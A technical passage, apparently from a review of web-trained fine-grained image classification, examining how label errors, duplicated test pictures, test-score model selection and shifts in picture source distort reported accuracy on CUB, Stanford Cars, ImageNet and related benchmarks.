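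A network can also score above the ceiling set by wrong labels. In a test set of 1,000 pictures, 40 of them (4%) wrongly labelled, a network that is always right scores 96%. A second network that gets 941 of the 960 correctly labelled pictures right and repeats 30 of the 40 mistakes scores 97.1%, although at most 95.1% of its answers are true. To learn these mistakes, the second network needs training pictures with the same kinds of mistakes. CUB's training pictures may have them, because they came through the same search and crowd workers as its test pictures.

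Thirty training runs of strong fine-grained networks on CUB suggest that networks repeat only some of the test set's labelling errors. In 133 of the 262 mislabelled test pictures, the true species is not one of the dataset's classes. Every run gave the test set's wrong label for 27 of these, probably because the bird looks much like the species it is labelled as. In the other 129, the true species is one of the classes. Every run repeated the wrong label for only one of these, while for 49 every run gave the experts' answer and was marked wrong. An error that every network is marked wrong for lowers the scores but doesn't change the ranking. The 27 are worse, because a network that had learned the real difference between the two species would be marked wrong for it.

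Mistakes in the test labels matter most when scores are close. Jo-SNC beats CA2C on birds by 16 pictures, and a network would gain that many by repeating 6% more of the 262 mistakes. Networks trained on Bing pictures don't learn these mistakes from CUB, but a search for "Hooded Oriole" may well return Black-hooded Orioles too, and a method that removed them from training would then lose marks on the test.

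The crowd workers also rejected correct pictures, an average of 11.6% per species across the 40 species for which experts checked all the original Flickr results. Van Horn and colleagues say that the rejected pictures tended to be the most difficult ones, which makes CUB's test easier than an unfiltered set of bird photographs would be.

### Cars and aircraft

Nobody seems to have published an expert count of label errors in Stanford Cars or FGVC-Aircraft. The closest for Stanford Cars is a post by Mauck (2023), *The Stanford Cars Dataset aka Cars196 contains many Fine-Grained Errors*, on the website of Cleanlab, which sells software for finding label errors. Mauck ran the dataset through that software and reports hundreds of wrong labels. One Jeep Grand Cherokee is labelled as a Dodge Durango, and other labels give the right make but the wrong model. Some pictures show two cars, and some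 show nothing on the class list.

"Hundreds" among 16,185 pictures could mean about 1% to 5%, and it counts pictures the software flagged, not errors a person confirmed. The best score on the test set gives a rough check on that range. A network that scores 97.1% disagrees with 2.9% of the test labels, so if more than 2.9% are wrong, the network must be repeating some of the mistakes.

### Label errors in ImageNet and nine other test sets

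The largest survey of test labels covers general datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten test sets, six of them made of pictures. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier to choose which ones people should look at:

1. They obtained class probabilities for every test picture from a classifier that had not trained on that picture.
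2. From these they estimated the share of wrong labels, on the assumption that errors depend only on the true class.
3. They ranked the pictures by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, and flagged as many of the lowest as the estimated share implied.
4. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged picture, beside examples of both classes, and chose the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, it counted as an error.

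On average, the workers upheld 51% of the flags. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% over the ten sets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of sketches. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use as its test set, had 2,916 errors in 50,000 pictures, or 6%.

"Error" is a broad term here. Most workers preferred the classifier's suggestion for 1,428 of the 2,916 pictures and chose neither label for 293. But another 597 pictures show both classes, so the given label is right but incomplete, and the workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

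The method also misses any wrong label that the classifier agrees with. To see how many, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, some flagged and some not, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' 5 seconds. They found a problem with 16% of the pictures that the method had not flagged, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. Weighting their results by the number of flagged and unflagged pictures gives roughly 5% with a clearly better label available, 4% to 5% where neither label fits, and 9% to 10%, again about half of the total, where both labels are correct because the picture shows both classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which compares several such checks, also describes one that found more than one valid label for over 21% of the pictures it covered.

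Perhaps 9% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong in the strict sense. Researchers often score networks trained on WebVision against these labels and, as Northcutt and colleagues point out, treat them as clean.

### When wrong labels change a ranking

Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 published networks on the ImageNet pictures that the workers had relabelled. NASNet, a very large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. They attribute this to large networks learning systematic labelling mistakes better than small ones do.

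On the whole validation set, correcting the labels barely changed the models' ranking, because relabelled pictures make up only 2.9% of the set. Removing correctly labelled pictures at random, to simulate a test set with more label errors, raised that share. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels once the share reached 9%. On CIFAR-10, a small network overtook a larger one of the same family after the share rose by about 5 percentage points.

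Part of the reversal may come from how the pictures were chosen. The relabelled group contains only pictures for which workers accepted a label suggested by the flagging classifier, a ResNet-50. Similar networks such as ResNet-18 should do well on these pictures. The experiment also assumes that the mistakes in a noisier test set would be of the same kind as those already found.

About 2% of the pictures in CUB's test set are labeled as one species on the list but show another, close to ImageNet's 2.9%. This suggests that wrong labels shouldn't reverse a gap of several points between two networks on birds, though they could easily reverse a gap of 0.3 points.

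Wrong labels do more damage in a test set than in a training set. Van Horn and colleagues showed this by randomly switching labels in NABirds, a set of 48,562 pictures curated by bird experts. When 5% or even 15% of the training labels were wrong, the error rate on correctly labeled test pictures rose by much less than 5 or 15 points. When they also corrupted the test labels, even 5% wrong labels clearly lowered the measured accuracy.

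The result was the same with real label errors. For 40 species, the study had experts check Flickr search results, then trained a classifier on different selections of the pictures and tested each on expert-checked pictures. Training on all 6,475 unchecked pictures gave 78% accuracy, as did training on the 5,257 that the experts approved. Training on the 1,277 pictures with votes from five workers gave 68%, because so few pictures were left. A dataset builder who can pay an ornithologist for a few thousand judgements should probably use them on the test set.

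### Newer ways of finding wrong labels

Since 2021 researchers have proposed several other ways of choosing which labels to check. *LEMoN* (2024) compares each picture and its label with their nearest neighbours in CLIP's picture and text features. To test it on real errors, its developers checked by hand the 200 pictures from each dataset that each method ranked most suspicious, without knowing which method had picked each one. In CIFAR-100, 20.5% of LEMoN's 200 had wrong labels, against 11% for a simpler method that measures how well CLIP matches the picture to the label. In CIFAR-10 the figures were 10% and 5.5%. About 80% to 90% of the labels LEMoN ranked most suspicious were correct, so somebody still has to check each one.

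Pal (2024), in *Improving Noisy Fine-Grained Datasets using Active Label Cleaning Framework*, proposed an order in which people should check possibly mislabeled pictures in CUB and Stanford Dogs. The method ranks a picture high if a network's prediction contradicts its label, and lower if the prediction is uncertain. Clear mistakes therefore come first, and they take few checks to fix. This order corrected more labels per check than a random order did. But Pal simulated the mistakes by switching 20% of annotators' answers to a related class, such as another species of albatross, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real errors either dataset contains.

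The most recent method, from *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses entropy, a measure of how unsure a prediction is. Entropy is about 0.67 for a 60:40 split between two classes and 0.06 for 99:1. After each pass through the training data, the method takes the entropy of each picture's prediction and gives it a plus sign if the top prediction matches the label and a minus sign if it doesn't. It then adds up these values over training. A mislabelled picture's total usually ends far below zero, while a difficult picture with a correct label often starts with minus signs and recovers.

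Li and colleagues set the cut-off for totals that are too low by moving a few randomly chosen pictures into an invented extra class and averaging their totals. For Web-bird, that would mean moving about 90 pictures. They report better detection than earlier methods, mostly on medical images. The cut-off might be too lenient for birds, because an invented class is a more obvious mistake than the name of a similar sparrow. A Black-hooded Oriole that the network confidently calls a Hooded Oriole gets plus signs throughout, so the method would also pass it as correct.

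### Copies of test pictures in the training set

Popular photographs appear on many websites, so an image search can return a picture that is also in the test set. A network trained on that picture can then label it from memory. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, looked for such overlaps in seven common datasets by comparing pictures' CLIP features. They counted pairs above one similarity threshold as identical and the remaining pairs above a slightly lower one as near-identical. Every dataset had some test pictures in its own training set or in a larger one. The thresholds were strict, and even the lower one caught only 16% of cropped, rotated and recoloured copies in a trial, so the counts are minimums.

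A copy can raise or lower the score, depending on its label. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on its validation set.

| Validation pictures | Number | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50,000 | 80.4% |
| Identical copy in training, same label | 11 | 100% |
| Identical copy in training, different label | 778 | 29.2% |
| Near-identical copy, same label | 812 | 96.1% |
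| Near-identical copy, different label | 868 | 31.0% |

Nearly all the identical copies have a different label from the original. *Flaws of ImageNet* suggests that ImageNet's builders removed duplicates only within each class, which would have left copies with different labels in place.

Most copies of test pictures in a web training set would probably have the right label, because a search for a species usually returns the photograph under that species' name. If 10% of the test pictures had such copies, and the network scored 96% on those and 75% on the rest, its overall score would be 2.1 points too high. The effect on published scores is often smaller. An open version of CLIP, trained on 400 million web pictures, scored 67.7% on the ImageNet pictures with near-identical copies in its training set and 53.5% on the rest. Few pictures had copies, so the overall score rose by only 0.6 points.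 Ramos and colleagues also cite a check by the original CLIP team, which found that up to 21.5% of a test set had copies in the training data. Overlap on that scale could considerably affect the high scores of vision-language models on Stanford Cars.

Krause and colleagues guarded against copies of test pictures with a learned measure of similarity. They converted each picture into a string of bits and counted the bits on which two pictures differ. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and copies with another resolution or a slightly different crop are usually within 8. Different views by one photographer reach about 10, and nearly all pairs beyond that are unrelated photographs. A person looked at 183 pairs at a distance of 16 and judged none of them too similar, but Krause and colleagues set the limit at 18 to be safe. For the large bird set, this removed 2,996 pictures that resembled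 a test picture in CUB or Birdsnap, a tiny loss for a collection of 10,982 species. Copies should therefore have raised Krause and colleagues' scores very little, and the removal can hardly have lowered them.

Sun and colleagues used a different rule and got very different results. They used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet to measure the distance between each test picture and each training picture in the same class. They then removed every training picture whose distance to a test picture was less than 1.01 times the smallest distance in the class. The nearest training picture always meets this condition, so the rule removes at least one picture from every class, even if the class contains no copies of test pictures.

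As described, the rule should remove very little more than that, but Sun and colleagues removed about 37% of the bird pictures, 23% of the car pictures and 9% of the aircraft pictures. For birds that is an average of 54 pictures per species, and it is unlikely that all 54 were within 1% of the single smallest distance. The number is more plausible if each test picture had its own threshold. The rule would then remove the nearest web picture to each of the 5,794 bird test pictures, along with any others almost as near. The total removed was 10,710, or just under two per test picture.

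On either reading, the rule selects the nearest pictures, whether or not they are copies. The results fit this. If copies were the reason for the losses, cars should have lost the most pictures, because Stanford Cars came partly from Bing, the source of the web pictures, while CUB came from Flickr. Instead, birds lost the most.

The rule probably keeps copies of test pictures from inflating the scores on WebFG-496, and Sun and colleagues found few duplicates when they looked through the closest remaining pairs. But it also discards the web pictures most useful for the test, such as a correctly labelled sparrow in the same pose as one in CUB. The scores on Web-bird are probably lower than they would be with those pictures included. This affects all the methods alike, so it matters more for comparing web training with curated training than for ranking the methods.

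A fixed threshold avoids this problem. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of discarded data-centre hardware, gives each picture a 64-bit perceptual hash, a short code that is nearly the same for nearly identical pictures. It groups pictures that differ from a central one in at most 6 bits, and assigns whole groups to training or testing. Pictures without copies are unaffected. With a random split, 75% of the test pictures would have had a near-copy in training. That figure is unusually high, partly because some of the source collections already contained altered copies of their own pictures.

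### Choosing a network by its test score

Many papers on label noise score the network on the test set after every pass through the training data and report the best result. Somebody with just search results would have no curated test set for picking the best pass, so they could reach that accuracy only by luck.

Albert and colleagues report both peak and final accuracy, which shows how much the result depends on which one is used. The table gives the results of their hardest CIFAR-100 test, with 40% closed-set and 40% open-set noise.

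| Method | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 41.4% | 18.5% |
| Mixup | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| Dynamic Bootstrapping, which partly replaces labels with predictions | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| Early-learning regularisation | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| EvidentialMix, which discards suspected open-set pictures | 24.2% | 1.6% |
| Jo-SRC | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| DSOS | 43.7% | 42.9% |

Plain training ranks third of the seven by peak accuracy, only 2.3 points behind DSOS, but sixth by final accuracy, 24.4 points behind. A paper could use peak accuracy to argue that noise-handling methods hardly help, or final accuracy to argue that they more than double accuracy. A careful user would stop plain training early by some imperfect rule and get a score between the two.

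With real search errors, too, the ranking of methods can depend on whether they are compared by peak or final accuracy. On Mini-ImageNet with image-search noise at rates of 30%, 50% and 80%, dropout's peak accuracy is 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than that of plain training, but its final accuracy is 1.5 to 2.2 points lower. The choice between peak and final accuracy matters much less for cars, since accuracy under image-search noise hardly falls after its peak.

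Even if accuracy does not fall during training, the best of many test scores overstates it. Suppose a network's accuracy has levelled off at 80% and varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of 20 such scores is on average about 0.9 points above the true level, which is more than the gap between the top methods on WebFG-496. A method that trains for more passes has more chances at a high score. The same bias arises when researchers try several settings and keep the one with the best test score. This is tempting on WebFG-496 because Sun and colleagues describe only web pictures for training and curated pictures for testing, with no third set for tuning.

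For mini-WebVision, Albert and colleagues used WebVision's validation pictures to choose when to stop training, then tested the network on ImageNet's. Their method, DSOS, scored 77.8% on WebVision and 74.4% on ImageNet. Tuning can't account for the whole gap, because the two sets also contain different pictures, but only the ImageNet score comes from pictures that weren't used for tuning.

### Choosing without clean labels

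That approach still needs a few thousand trusted labels for the first set. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, argues that noisy labels are often good enough. The user sets aside part of the web training set without checking its labels and stops training when accuracy on those labels is highest.

With symmetric noise, accuracy on the noisy labels rises with true accuracy as long as the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. If the network's true accuracy is *A* and the noise rate is *η*, its accuracy on the noisy labels is *A*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *A*)*η*/(*K* − 1). With 200 classes and 35% noise, a network with a true accuracy of 75% would score 48.8% on the noisy labels, and one with 80% would score 52.0%. Both scores are far too low, but they rank the networks correctly. Krause and colleagues similarly relied on noisy labels when they held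 out 1% of their web pictures to set their training schedule.

Validation on held-out web labels fails where plain training fails, on pictures whose most frequent label is wrong. A network that learns the wrong name for these pictures scores higher than one that identifies the bird correctly. A tenth of Web-bird is only about 1,800 pictures, so each score has a margin of error of more than 2 points, although comparing two networks on the same pictures is more precise. Setting pictures aside also leaves fewer for training.

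Label Wave, from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, decides when to stop training without using held-out pictures. It counts the training predictions that changed since the previous pass and averages this count over several recent passes. It stops at the first low point, once the average has failed to improve a set number of times. The count falls at first because the network is learning patterns that many pictures share. When the network begins to fit wrong labels, its predictions for other pictures become less steady and the count rises. In one experiment, the network could no longer consistently predict more than half of the correctly labelled training pictures after that point.

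The method relies on there being such a turning point, which may not be clear for car models with image-search noise.

Near-copies can also make a held-out set unreliable. Search results often include the same photograph from several websites, and all the copies have the same label, right or wrong. If one copy is in the training set and another is held out, a network that memorises the wrong label is scored as correct on the held-out copy, and the user stops training too late. Grouping near-identical pictures before the split, as *E-Waste-Bench* did, prevents this without any expert labels.

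## Tests on pictures from other sources

Even a test set with perfect labels and no copies in the training data measures accuracy only on pictures like its own. CUB's pictures came from Flickr, and crowd workers threw out many of the harder ones, but someone photographing a bird in a hedge may not get a clear view. Several studies have measured the effect on accuracy by keeping the classes and changing the test pictures. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points in one study and from 74% to 8.5% in another.

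### The 200 CUB birds on iNaturalist

Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020), in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, collected up to 100 iNaturalist photographs of each CUB species, 19,698 in all. They took only photographs whose species iNaturalist's users agreed on, but did no other filtering, so a few show just a nest or eggs. They then trained five fine-grained classification methods on CUB's training pictures.

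| Method | What it adds to an ordinary network | CUB test | CUB with corrected labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxEnt | a penalty for overconfident predictions | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| DCL | practice on pictures with scrambled regions | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| MPN-COV | a measure of how image features vary together | 87.9% | 90.8% |
| S3N | closer views of the most telling regions | 87.9% | 90.5% |
| WS-DAN | training pictures with key regions enlarged or hidden | 89.2% | 91.4% |

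The same kinds of network misnamed about one bird in eight on CUB's test and about half of those in the iNaturalist photographs, a loss of nearly 40 points in accuracy. By comparison, the five methods differed by at most 2.1 points on CUB, and correcting the labels in both training and test pictures added only 2 to 3 points.

CUB scores can also keep rising without being very informative. Anderson and colleagues reached 95.53% on CUB by averaging the predictions of ten networks, five WS-DAN and five MPN-COV. Because some test labels are wrong, a network that named every bird correctly would score only 95.48%, so the combination must have matched some of the wrong labels.

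They also looked through the pictures that all five methods got wrong, which meant 192 pictures in the corrected CUB test and hundreds from iNaturalist. They sorted these by eye into four groups:

- The species has close look-alikes. The Common Tern, which resembles the Arctic Tern, was the second hardest species in the corrected CUB test, at 48.8%.
- The bird is off to one side, shares the picture with other animals, or is missing, with only a nest or a feather to go on.
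- The pose, plumage or background is rare in the training pictures, such as a nestling or a bird in flight.
- The picture is too dark or blurred, a branch hides the bird, or the bird is too far away.

Off-centre and missing birds were much more common among the iNaturalist errors. The sorting was subjective, as they say themselves.

In 2024 the group published iCub, a tidier version of the test set, in *Elusive Images* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues). They removed flocks and pictures with several species by hand, and drew a box around the bird in each of the remaining 16,876 photographs. They then trained five networks on CUB with each of six methods, and counted how many of the 30 networks got each picture right. Compared with CUB, iCub had far fewer pictures that every network got right and more that every network got wrong. Some CUB species were easy for all 30 networks, but no iCub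 species was.

Removing the flocks and the pictures with several species therefore didn't solve the problem. One remaining cause is size, because birds in iCub often fill much less of the frame. Fewer networks identified the smaller birds correctly, while a bird's distance from the centre made little difference. Size hardly mattered on CUB, so testing only on CUB would not reveal this weakness. A simple follow-up could use the boxes to crop each iCub photograph to the bird, then test again to see how much of the accuracy loss disappears.

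### One web training set, two test sets

WebVision uses the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so a network trained on its search results can be tested on both test sets. WebVision's test pictures come from the same kind of search as its training pictures, but crowd workers approved them, while ImageNet's test pictures come from an older, separate collection. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* reports scores on both test sets for networks trained on all 2.4 million WebVision pictures.

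| Training method | Also used some checked labels | WebVision test | ImageNet test | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | no | 70.9% | 61.7% | 9.2 |
| CleanNet | yes | 69.1% | 61.0% | 8.1 |
| MentorNet | yes | 72.6% | 64.2% | 8.4 |
| CurriculumNet | yes | 72.1% | 64.8% | 7.3 |
| MentorMix | no | 74.3% | 67.5% | 6.8 |

Every method scores lower on ImageNet's test set than on WebVision's, but wrong labels in ImageNet could account for some of the drop. If 9% of its test labels are wrong and a network never predicts those wrong labels, a true accuracy of 70.9% for ordinary training would be measured as 64.5%, and 74.3% for MentorMix as 67.6%, almost exactly what it scored. Wrong test labels could then explain all of MentorMix's drop and all but about 3 points of the drop for ordinary training. This estimate is close to an upper limit, because networks do predict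 some of the wrong labels and WebVision's test set also has errors.

MentorMix, which gives less weight to pictures that seem mislabeled and blends pictures together, beats ordinary training by 3.4 points on WebVision's test and by 5.8 on ImageNet's. So a test drawn from the same source as the training pictures may understate how much a noise-handling method helps. One reason may be that crowd workers accept some look-alikes, which would put the same mistakes into WebVision's training and test pictures. Learning those mistakes would then raise a network's score on WebVision's test but not on ImageNet's. Jiang and colleagues didn't check this explanation.

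The ranking of methods can also change with the test set. MentorNet beats CurriculumNet by 0.5 points on one test and loses by 0.6 on the other. These gaps may be partly due to chance, but they are at least as large as the gaps between the top methods on WebFG-496.

### Cars for sale and cars in the street

Photographs of cars on the web are mostly large and clear, and many come from people trying to sell the car. Pictures from traffic cameras and from cameras on passing cars are worse.

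Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) introduced the CompCars dataset in *A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification*. It has 136,727 pictures of whole cars from car forums, other websites and search engines, and 44,481 pictures from surveillance cameras, some taken at night or in fog. They trained a network on the web pictures and tested it on the surveillance pictures, but published only eight example predictions and no accuracy. They thought the examples suggested that what the network learned might transfer to surveillance pictures.

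They did publish accuracies for networks trained and tested on the same kind of picture. The best scored 91.2% on web pictures of 431 car models and 98.4% on surveillance pictures of 281 models. The surveillance pictures were easier despite the weather because every car faces the camera. The choice of network also mattered much less on surveillance pictures. AlexNet, the oldest of the three they tried, trailed the best by 0.4 points on those and by 9.3 on web pictures.

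Cars may therefore be easier to classify in pictures from a toll-gate camera than in web pictures, provided somebody has labelled enough pictures from that camera. A test on web pictures would not show this. Stanford Cars would be a particularly poor guide for a camera that films cars from behind because, as Yang and colleagues note, most of its pictures show the front and one side.

In *Fine-grained Recognition in the Wild*, Gebru, Hoffman and Fei-Fei (2017) measured the loss using pictures from three car-sales websites and from Google Street View. They limited the test to 170 common classes, each with at least 100 Street View pictures. A class is a combination of make, model, body type and range of years. On average, the car covered about 147,000 pixels in a sales picture and 9,100 in a Street View picture, equivalent to squares about 380 and 95 pixels wide.

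| Trained on | Tested on | Exact class (170) | Model (89) | Make (17) | Body type (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales sites | Sales sites | 73.9% | 82.2% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| Sales sites | Street View | 8.5% | 18.2% | 36.2% | 59.7% |
| Street View | Street View | 18.9% | 31.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% |
| Both | Street View | 27.9% | 41.1% | 56.4% | 75.8% |

The fall from 73.9% to 8.5% has at least two causes, which the other rows help to separate. Training on Street View pictures gave only 18.9%, so these pictures are very hard even for a network trained on many like them. Training on both sources gave 27.9%, which is 19.4 points better than training on sales pictures alone, so at least that much of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test pictures. Most of the rest probably comes from detail missing from small, blurred pictures. In the CompCars experiments, the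 taillight was the most useful single part of a car for naming the model, probably in part because the model name is printed next to it, which is unreadable at 95 pixels.

Accuracy also falls more for finer distinctions. The network trained on sales pictures kept about two thirds of its accuracy on body type, but only about a ninth on the exact class. An application that only has to tell vans from saloons would lose much less accuracy when the source of the pictures changes.

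Gebru and colleagues then adapted the network without any Street View labels. They trained it to predict make, model and body type as well as the exact class, with a penalty when the answers contradicted each other. They also gave it unlabelled Street View pictures and trained it to favour image features that don't reveal which source a picture came from. Together these steps raised accuracy from 9.3% to 19.1%, about the same as training on labelled Street View pictures alone.

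Adding labelled Street View pictures for only the 85 classes that had the most resulted in just 4.1% accuracy on the other 85 classes. The network had presumably learned to assign any small, blurry car to one of the first 85. With the full adaptation method, accuracy on the other classes was 19.1%. Collecting field pictures only for the common classes could therefore reduce accuracy on the rare ones.

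Other researchers have since used the same data to compare adaptation methods. *Deep Residual Correction Network for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2020) compares four networks on adapting from sales pictures to Street View and reports that its own method generalises well. The 8.5% is now out of date, because it comes from a network that follows a 2012 design. SigLIP reaches 95% on Stanford Cars from class names alone, and would surely do better on Street View than that network. It is unclear how much of the gap it would close, since even a stronger network can't read a badge that the camera didn't record.

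### Ten thousand species on Flickr

Krause and colleagues ran the largest test of a network trained on search results. No curated test set existed for their full lists of classes, so they made a rough one from Flickr. They searched for up to 25 photographs per class, kept those whose title contained the exact class name, and removed any that resembled a training picture.

| Subject | Classes | Test photographs | Average per class | Accuracy | Accuracy, averaged over 144 crops |
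| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 10,982 | 42,115 | 3.8 | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| Butterflies and moths | 14,553 | 42,046 | 2.9 | 65.9% | 68.1% |
| Aircraft | 409 | 3,131 | 7.7 | 72.7% | 77.5% |

The 73.1% and the 91.9% that the same approach scored on CUB measure different things, so the 19-point gap between them doesn't show how much accuracy the network lost outside the curated test.

The photographers supplied the labels, and no expert checked them. Suppose the 16% error rate that Krause and colleagues cite for bird species on Flickr holds here, and let *a* be the network's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs and *r* the share of wrong labels that it repeats. Then 73.1% = 0.84*a* + 0.16*r*. If the network never repeats a wrong label, *a* is 87.0%. If it repeats half of them, *a* is 77.5%. The second case is plausible because the network learned from web pages whose writers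 may confuse the same species as Flickr's photographers.

The number of classes matters at least as much. The list of 10,982 species includes the closest relatives of nearly every bird as possible wrong answers, and most of those relatives are missing from CUB's 200 species. Krause and colleagues found that 74.3% of the errors confused two species of the same genus. Errors made up 26.9% of all answers and same-genus errors made up 20.0%, so the network got the genus right 93.1% of the time. Only 7.4% of the errors, or 2% of all answers, confused species that shared no closer grouping than birds as a whole.

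The photographs are also unlikely to be typical of what people take. Someone who puts the exact species name in a title has usually identified the bird, which is easier with a good view of it. The cap of 25 photographs makes common species count for less than they would in practice, and species with no matching photographs don't count at all.

A network trained on image-search results without any checked labels identified the correct species about three times in four when tested on photographs from another site. It had nearly 11,000 species to choose from, so random guessing would be right about once in 11,000 tries.

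### Does training on web pictures travel better?

These studies don't show whether a network trained on web pictures loses more or less accuracy in the field than one trained on curated pictures. The CUB networks, trained on curated pictures, lost nearly 40 points on iNaturalist, while the WebVision networks, trained on search results, lost 7 to 9 on ImageNet. But ImageNet's test pictures are much more like WebVision's than iNaturalist's are like CUB's, and most of the 1,000 classes are easier to tell apart than species of tern. The car networks, trained on pictures from sales websites, lost the most, 65 points, mainly because Street View pictures are so much harder.

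To settle the question, an experimenter could train one network design twice, once on curated pictures and once on search results for the same classes, and test both versions on a third source. None of these studies did that. It could be done for birds, because CUB and Web-bird cover the same 200 species and iCub could be the third source. The experimenter would first have to remove any iNaturalist photographs from Web-bird, because Bing may well have returned some.

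There are reasons to expect either result. Search results show a species in more poses, places and plumages than CUB's 30 training pictures can, which should help with the third group of errors that Anderson and colleagues found. They also include nests, which the people who chose CUB's pictures presumably rejected. But search engines tend to put clear, well-framed pictures first. Gebru and colleagues expected networks like Krause's to do poorly on real-world photographs because they learn from field guides and product shots. Their prediction was about web training in general, but their experiment only tested sales pictures.

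Either kind of training can also teach a network the wrong clues. IEEE's *Fine-grained image recognition* warns that networks often learn a species' usual habitat, the colour of the sky or the habits of photographers instead of what the bird looks like. Such clues work on a test set from the same source as the training pictures but fail on pictures from other sources. Adding more training pictures from the original source doesn't remove these clues.

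### Pictures of nothing on the list

The tests above assume that every picture shows one of the listed classes, apart from an occasional nest. But people who use a bird app will also photograph squirrels, garden ornaments and birds that aren't on the list.

Maps and T-shirts among the training pictures may do little harm on a curated test, as Krause and colleagues guessed, but they can cause errors in an app. A network that has learned from range maps filed under "Hooded Oriole" may confidently call the next map a Hooded Oriole, and this error won't show up on the curated test. Networks trained on curated pictures can also make confident errors. As IEEE points out, a system trained on 200 bird species will confidently give one of their names to a bird of a 201st species unless its designers have built in a way to decline.

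If a network always answers and correctly identifies a share *a* of the listed birds, and a share *u* of uploads show none of them, its accuracy on all uploads is *a*(1 − *u*). With 92% accuracy on listed birds and 30% of uploads showing none, that is 0.92 × 0.70 = 64.4%. If the photographs of listed birds are as hard as Anderson and colleagues' iNaturalist pictures, on which accuracy was 50%, it is 35%.

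Letting the network decline when it is unsure changes the sum a good deal. Suppose it declines 80% of the pictures that show no listed bird and, by mistake, 10% of those that do. Suppose also that 40% of the listed birds it declines are ones it would have misnamed anyway. Out of 1,000 uploads:

| Outcome | Always answers | Can decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed bird, right name | 644 | 602 |
| Listed bird, wrong name | 56 | 28 |
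| Listed bird, declined | 0 | 70 |
| No listed bird, given a name anyway | 300 | 60 |
| No listed bird, declined | 0 | 240 |

The second network handles 842 uploads correctly, compared with 644 for the first. This counts a refusal as correct when the picture shows no listed bird. When the second network gives a name, it is right 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the first. But on a curated test, where every picture shows a listed bird, the second network would score 86% and the first 92%, so a researcher who chose by that score would pick the network that is worse for the user.

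The 80% is an assumption, and it would be too optimistic for birds of unlisted species. Declining a photo of a squirrel is much easier than declining one of a Black-hooded Oriole when the list contains the Hooded Oriole. A useful test would count non-birds and unlisted birds separately, and its builder would need to find out how often users upload each. That depends on where the users live, since a list of 200 North American species covers most of the birds in an Ohio garden but almost none of those in a garden in India.

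### Common classes and rare ones

Test sets, including iCub with up to 100 pictures per species, usually have about the same number of pictures for every class. Real uploads are not balanced this way. Suppose a network is 95% accurate on one class and 50% on another. In a balanced test it scores (95 + 50)/2 = 72.5%. The same network scores (95 + 9 × 50)/10 = 54.5% if the hard class is nine times as common in use, and 90.5% if the easy class is nine times as common.

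This could happen with real birds such as the Common Tern. In the corrected CUB test, the five methods averaged 48.8% accuracy on Common Terns and about 91% overall. If 40% of the uploads from a tern colony were Common Terns, and the network did as well as usual on everything else, it would be right on about 74% of all the uploads.

This correction requires knowing how common each class will be, so that each class's accuracy can be multiplied by its share of the uploads and the results added. But curated sets measure the accuracy of a single class very imprecisely. CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Cutting that to 5 points would take about 384 pictures per species, or 77,000 for all 200.

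The same information can improve the network's answers. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of each species gives a blurred tern a 60% chance of being a Common Tern and a 40% chance of being an Arctic Tern. At a place where Arctic Terns are nine times as common, the odds become 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 9, so the bird is an Arctic Tern with a probability of 86%. This works only if the network is right about 60% of the time when it gives a 60% chance, which a builder with only noisy web labels generally can't check. It also requires the class frequencies in the training set, which are nearly equal in Web-bird but in WebiNat-5089 depend on how many pictures of each species the search engine returned.
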